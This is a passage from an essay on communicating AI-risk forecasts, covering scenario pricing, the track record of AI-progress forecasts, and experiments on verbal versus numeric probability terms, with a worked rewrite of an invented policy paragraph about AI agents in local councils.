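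A simplified version of the paper's model shows the benefit. Suppose that one kind of AI accident has already happened, recurs about once in five years and costs £1 billion, so the expected loss is £0.2 billion a year. Now the writers imagine an attack that would cost £400 billion, and the underwriters give it a 1 in 500 chance each year. That adds £0.8 billion a year, so an insurer who looked only at past accidents would have counted a fifth of the total expected loss.

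But the £0.8 billion depends on the 1 in 500, and the Atlanta exercise covered only losses. Insurers know a great deal about what a bomb does to offices, but it is much harder to estimate how often someone will set one off there, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can make the equivalent estimate for AI. The method is still useful for a danger whose steps people can study one at a time, as long as they remember that the steps may depend on one another. It also guards against exaggeration, because an underwriter who has to price a specific story may find that it makes no sense. Keeping the two teams apart helps with this, since people who have spent a month developing a disaster scenario are probably not the best judges of its odds.

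### Where people can check AI forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on them. Todd (2026) examined 18 months of that record in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd included his own forecasts, which were bolder than most.

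| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a great open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
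| Large effects on GDP and employment by 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is a slight exaggeration. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the true figure was 40.7%. The median was also right on one other test and fairly close on two more. The clear miss was again an underestimate, by 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking.

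Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, after many earlier misses, leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. AI solved one within months. He also reports that AI forecasting systems now match the best people on ordinary questions but make the same mistake about AI. The misses aren't independent, because nearly all of them come from underestimating the speed of AI progress. A dozen of them are therefore good evidence of that one error but weak evidence that forecasters lack skill in general.

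Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who trusts the tournament's figures at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. On the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. So there is less reason than in 2022 to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, though the answers to those questions don't show that 3% is right.

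An estimate of extinction depends on more than the speed of progress. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.4% by combining a 40% chance that AI will surpass people at everything by 2100 with a 1% chance of extinction if it does. The record is a good reason to raise the 40%, but even at 100%, the total would be only 1%. To reach 3%, the forecaster would also have to raise the chance that such an AI kills everyone, and test scores are poor evidence about that. Faster progress might raise that chance too, by leaving people less time to prepare. The experts on the 2026 panel thought so, and rated a catastrophe five times as likely if progress was rapid.

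How people would use that time depends on companies and governments, and forecasters have a worse record of predicting what they do. Extending past trends works well for computing power but badly for elections. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that the technical forecasts in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote before *AI 2027*, mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't.

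Field's survey shows that AI's progress so far can settle some of the disagreement among experts, but not all of it. Of his experts, 42% agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. That is a forecast about timing, and the past two years have made it much harder to defend. In the same survey, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and even an AI that passed every mathematics test would not show whether they are right.

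## How can a policy text keep the two kinds of claim apart?

A writer with an estimate still has to make sure readers understand it as intended. The usual method is to print a likelihood scale once, in a table, and then use only its words. Psychologists have found that printing the numbers in the sentence itself works much better.

### Numbers beside the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 people from around the University of Illinois 13 sentences from an IPCC report, some slightly altered. One group saw the sentences with probabilities given only in words. A second could also open the IPCC's table of what those words mean at any time. Two more groups saw a range of percentages beside each word. Everyone then estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind.

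| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the numbers, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. Access to the table helped only slightly. Printing the numbers cut the share of answers outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%, so many readers still gave a figure outside the range printed in front of them. The wording of the sentences probably contributed to the errors. One stated that it was unlikely that there had *not* been significant warming, and a reader who loses track of the negatives will answer at the wrong end of the scale.

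Readers also noticed how wide the range was. People who saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's official ones gave "very likely" a spread of 11 points, compared with 23 for people who saw the official range. A writer can therefore show how firm an estimate is through the width of the range, as Budescu and colleagues recommend. They also recommend defining the event precisely. The IPCC called a "large abrupt transition" in a system of ocean currents very unlikely, but readers who agree about "very unlikely" may still disagree about "large". The NCSC's forecast had the same problem with the word "advanced".

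A much larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), gave similar results across almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the words reduced this error and made interpretations more consistent across languages. This matters for reports with international readers, since *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' were.

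### Why a table at the front isn't enough

The IPCC's probability bands overlap, which may confuse readers. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, used the American scale from Directive 203, whose bands hardly overlap. They showed 924 people, mostly Australians, eight statements from US intelligence reports, and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers could have meant.

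They scored each answer by its overlap with the official range. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
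| Range appears when the reader points at the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people who had a link to the table clicked it, and they consulted it for an average of two statements out of eight. Even this group reached an overlap of only 44%. Hurried readers of a policy report are unlikely to look things up more often than volunteers in an experiment about probability.

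### Words, numbers or both

The bracketed format still leaves open whether the word has any effect on readers. Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested this in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* with 1,202 Canadians and Americans, using NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Participants saw the scale and then read an invented forecast that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or that half would die. Some forecasts gave only the word, some only the range, and some both.

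When people saw only a word, 40% of their best estimates fell inside NATO's range. When they saw the range, with or without the word, 69% did. People who saw only a word had looked at the scale moments earlier, yet their median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%. The word "half" in the forecast may have pushed some of them towards that answer, but people who saw the range also read that word, and few of them answered 50%.

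About one in nine of the people who saw only a word gave 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimate. Mandel and Irwin suspect that this group can't easily connect such words with numbers. These people were no worse at arithmetic than the others.

Mandel and Irwin conclude that organisations should drop probability words such as "likely" and use numbers alone. They argue that readers can misunderstand "likely (60–90%)" because the brackets define the word but look like the analyst's own range for this event. If the analyst believes 70–75%, the reader can't tell. Budescu would keep the words and let writers narrow the range beside them, as in "likely (65–75%)". Both formats were equally clear in the experiment, so including a number matters more than which format is used. I would use the number alone for low probabilities, because "unlikely" draws readers' attention to the event not happening.

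Another approach is to change the scale to fit what people already think the words mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built two such scales from American answers and tested them on answers from Britain and Australia. Between 41% and 50% of best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's. But on one of the new scales "very likely" covers 65% to 100%, so a minister deciding whether to rely on a safeguard could not tell from that phrase whether it has a 70% or a 99% chance of working.

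### What rounding to words costs

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to introduce a different question. How much does a forecast lose by using a word that covers many numbers, even when the reader knows exactly which range the word stands for?

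Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced each percentage with the middle of the band it fell in, then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. The last column is for superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year.

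| Vocabulary | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands, as when "we judge" means only "more likely than not" | 31.4% | 562% |

Superforecasters' losses are so large mainly because they often give forecasts near 0 or 100%. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says so. The average Brier score is 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099. With two bands, the forecast becomes 25%, and the average rises to 0.01 × 0.75² + 0.99 × 0.25² = 0.0675, which is 582% worse. On Directive 203's scale, the forecast becomes 3%, the middle of "almost no chance", and the score is only 4% worse.

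For most writers, then, using a good seven-band scale loses almost no accuracy, while using phrases like "we judge" loses a lot. "Could" doesn't even divide probabilities into two bands. A reader who treated every forecast as 50% would score 0.25, which is worse than the volunteers' average of 0.153.

Exact numbers help most with rare events, as Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, and many of the AI risks that worry governments are presumably rare. However, the average forecast in the tournament was made 76 days before its question closed, while policy reports about AI usually look years ahead. Forecasters may not be able to tell a 2% chance from a 4% chance that far in advance.

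The tournament result conflicts with the earlier experiment in which percentages made national security officials' estimates worse. I think both results are right, because the tournament's volunteers had made at least 25 forecasts in a year and the officials had little practice. A first-time forecaster may do better by choosing a band from a scale and then printing the band's numbers.

### Three objections to numbers

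In experiments on officials by Friedman and colleagues, percentages tended to make people more cautious and didn't increase support even for proposals with good odds. These results count against the objection that numbers look more exact than they are. Friedman and colleagues also record that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which put percentages in its reports in 1976, wrote in 2015 that it "does not condone" them.

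The rounding study also counts against the objection, because the detail that a cautious editor would remove did contain information. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, a co-author, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that using words or too few categories made geopolitical forecasts less accurate. A range such as "10–30%" addresses much of the remaining concern, because it doesn't look precise and a writer who can't defend 20% may well be able to defend the range.

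Some analysts get used to using numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose head, Alan Barnes, had it print odds in tenths beside its words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, and disliked percentages most because they looked like measurements. Barnes reported that people got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgements. He was assessing his own project, so this is fairly weak evidence, though the trial lasted eight years.

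Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which writers preferred words and readers preferred numbers. The writers' preference is strong. In one collection of tweets by the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the forecasts that expressed a probability did so in words, although meteorologists have been calculating percentages for decades.

A better version of this objection is that many readers are bad with numbers. But people with weaker number skills also understood the verbal scales less well, in both Wintle and colleagues' experiment and Mandel and Irwin's. Using words doesn't remove the difficulty, because readers have to know the scale to understand the word.

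It is largely true that numbers make it easier to blame the forecaster. Ho and colleagues note that numbers can make writers more accountable and expose their errors. A writer who says "a fair chance" can decide afterwards what it meant, a habit that researchers call elastic redefinition. Greater accountability helps readers but leaves the writer more open to blame.

In Collins and Mandel's experiment on financial advisers, when the stock failed to rise, people preferred the adviser who had said "unlikely" to the one who had given a number. An event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five, so an adviser who cares only about reputation should usually choose the word. For a grave event, though, people will judge the forecaster most harshly if it happens, and in that case the number gives more protection. Forecasters can also come to regret vague wording. The general who wrote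 "a fair chance of success" was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures.

### One paragraph, rewritten

Here is an invented paragraph of a kind that is common in think-tank reports on AI:

> AI agents are transforming local government. Councils that use them already process planning applications in half the time. Agents are set to spread to most councils by 2030 and will save taxpayers £2 billion a year. But criminals could trick the agents into paying fraudulent benefit claims, and a fault in a widely used model could cut off payments to millions of people.

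The table labels each claim as an observation, a possibility, a conditional or a probability. Every forecast needs a checkable event, a date, any condition it depends on, a probability or a range, and the writer's confidence. All the figures are invented.

| Original | Kind | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents are transforming local government. | Observation | Of the country's 300 councils, 12 used AI agents on planning applications in June 2026. |
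| Councils that use them already process planning applications in half the time. | Observation | Those 12 councils took seven weeks on average to decide an application in June, down from ten in January. One of them halved its time. |
| Agents are set to spread to most councils by 2030 | Probability | There is a 60–80% chance that more than 150 councils will use agents on planning applications at the end of 2030. Our confidence in this estimate is moderate, because it rests on councils' stated plans. |
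| and will save taxpayers £2 billion a year. | Conditional | If all 300 councils use agents and cut their budgets to match the time saved, there is an 80% chance that they will save £1–2 billion a year. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because it scales up from 12 councils. The chance that both conditions will hold by the end of 2030 is 5–10%. |
| But criminals could trick them into paying fraudulent benefit claims, | Observation, then probability | In a test in March 2026, an agent approved 3 of 40 fraudulent benefit claims. There is a 20–30% chance that at least one council will lose more than £1 million to this kind of fraud by the end of 2028. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because no council uses agents for benefits yet. |
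| and a fault in a widely used model could cut off payments to millions of people. | Possibility | It is possible that, before 2031, a fault in a model that many councils share will stop benefit payments to more than a million people for at least a week. We cannot say how likely this is, because no council uses agents for benefits yet and nobody has tested how such a fault would spread. An emergency payment system would cost £5 million a year and prevent half of the £1 billion of harm, so it is worth buying if the yearly chance of such a failure is above 1%. |

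The £2 billion figure changes most in the rewrite. It was the top of a range that depended on two conditions, which together had at most a 10% chance. The original used "will", but the chance of saving £1–2 billion by this route is 0.8 × 5–10%, or 4–8%. The rewrite also shows that the imaginary authors never calculated what happens if about 200 councils adopt agents and turn half of the saved time into cash, which a minister needs to know.

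The first "could" contained two claims. One is that an agent has the ability to fall for a fraudulent claim, which testers can observe. The other is a forecast that criminals will make serious money from it. Separating them shows that there is good evidence for the ability but little for the forecast.

The confidence ratings are in their own sentences, as Directive 203 requires, and each comes with a reason. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, note that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define confidence. "Low confidence" alone may therefore be no clearer than "could", but a reader can assess a reason such as "because it scales up from 12 councils".

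### When there are no odds to give

The last row is the hardest because readers disagree too widely about what "possible" means for the word to be enough. The next sentence therefore says that the writers have no estimate and explains why, which also shows what research would produce one. If testers studied how a fault spreads between councils, the claim might move from the "possibility" row to the "probability" row.

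A careless reader may still treat "we cannot say how likely" as "very unlikely", the mistake Alexander attributed to Cowen in the dispute about extinction. The break-even figure helps prevent this. For the payment-system safeguard it is 5 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 1%, which requires no estimate of how likely the failure is. A reader who thinks a yearly chance of 1% is plausible has a reason to buy the emergency system. A sceptic has to argue that the chance is lower, or that the system would cost more or work less well. The figure is only as reliable as the estimates of cost and harm, so a writer who also can't estimate those should leave it out and describe the danger.

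Nobody has tested these four labels on readers. The experiments support printing the numbers in the sentence, but I am guessing that readers would notice the difference between "conditional" and "probability".

### Length, force and who would object

The rewrite is about four and a half times as long as the original paragraph (277 words against 62). A 40-page report treated this way throughout would be unreadable. Budescu and colleagues accept that working out a separate range for every probability term would be impractical, and suggest default ranges for ordinary cases. A sensible rule is to do the full rewrite only for claims that a decision depends on, and to delete most of the others, such as "AI agents are transforming local government".

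The estimates also take time, because someone has to ask each author for a number and deal with the disagreements, as Kent found with his board. Authors who have agreed on the word "could" may not welcome learning that their estimates differ.

The rewrite is less exciting, but it doesn't weaken every claim equally. In the earlier experiments on cosmetics and medicines, "can" favoured the product in both promises and warnings. If readers respond to claims about AI in the same way, the rewrite weakens the claim of a £2 billion saving most, and "3 of 40 fraudulent claims" may worry readers more than "could trick them" did.

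A company that sells agents to councils and a minister who has already announced the £2 billion therefore both have good reason to resist. Campaigners who warn about the shared fault have a reason too, because they would have to print "we cannot say how likely this is" under their most alarming claim. Press officers will object to all of it, because two conditions and a confidence rating do not fit in a headline.

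They could still use "60–80% chance that most councils will use AI agents by 2030", which is short enough for a headline. It would also keep its meaning better when copied than the NCSC's "almost certainly", which ITPro published without its percentages.
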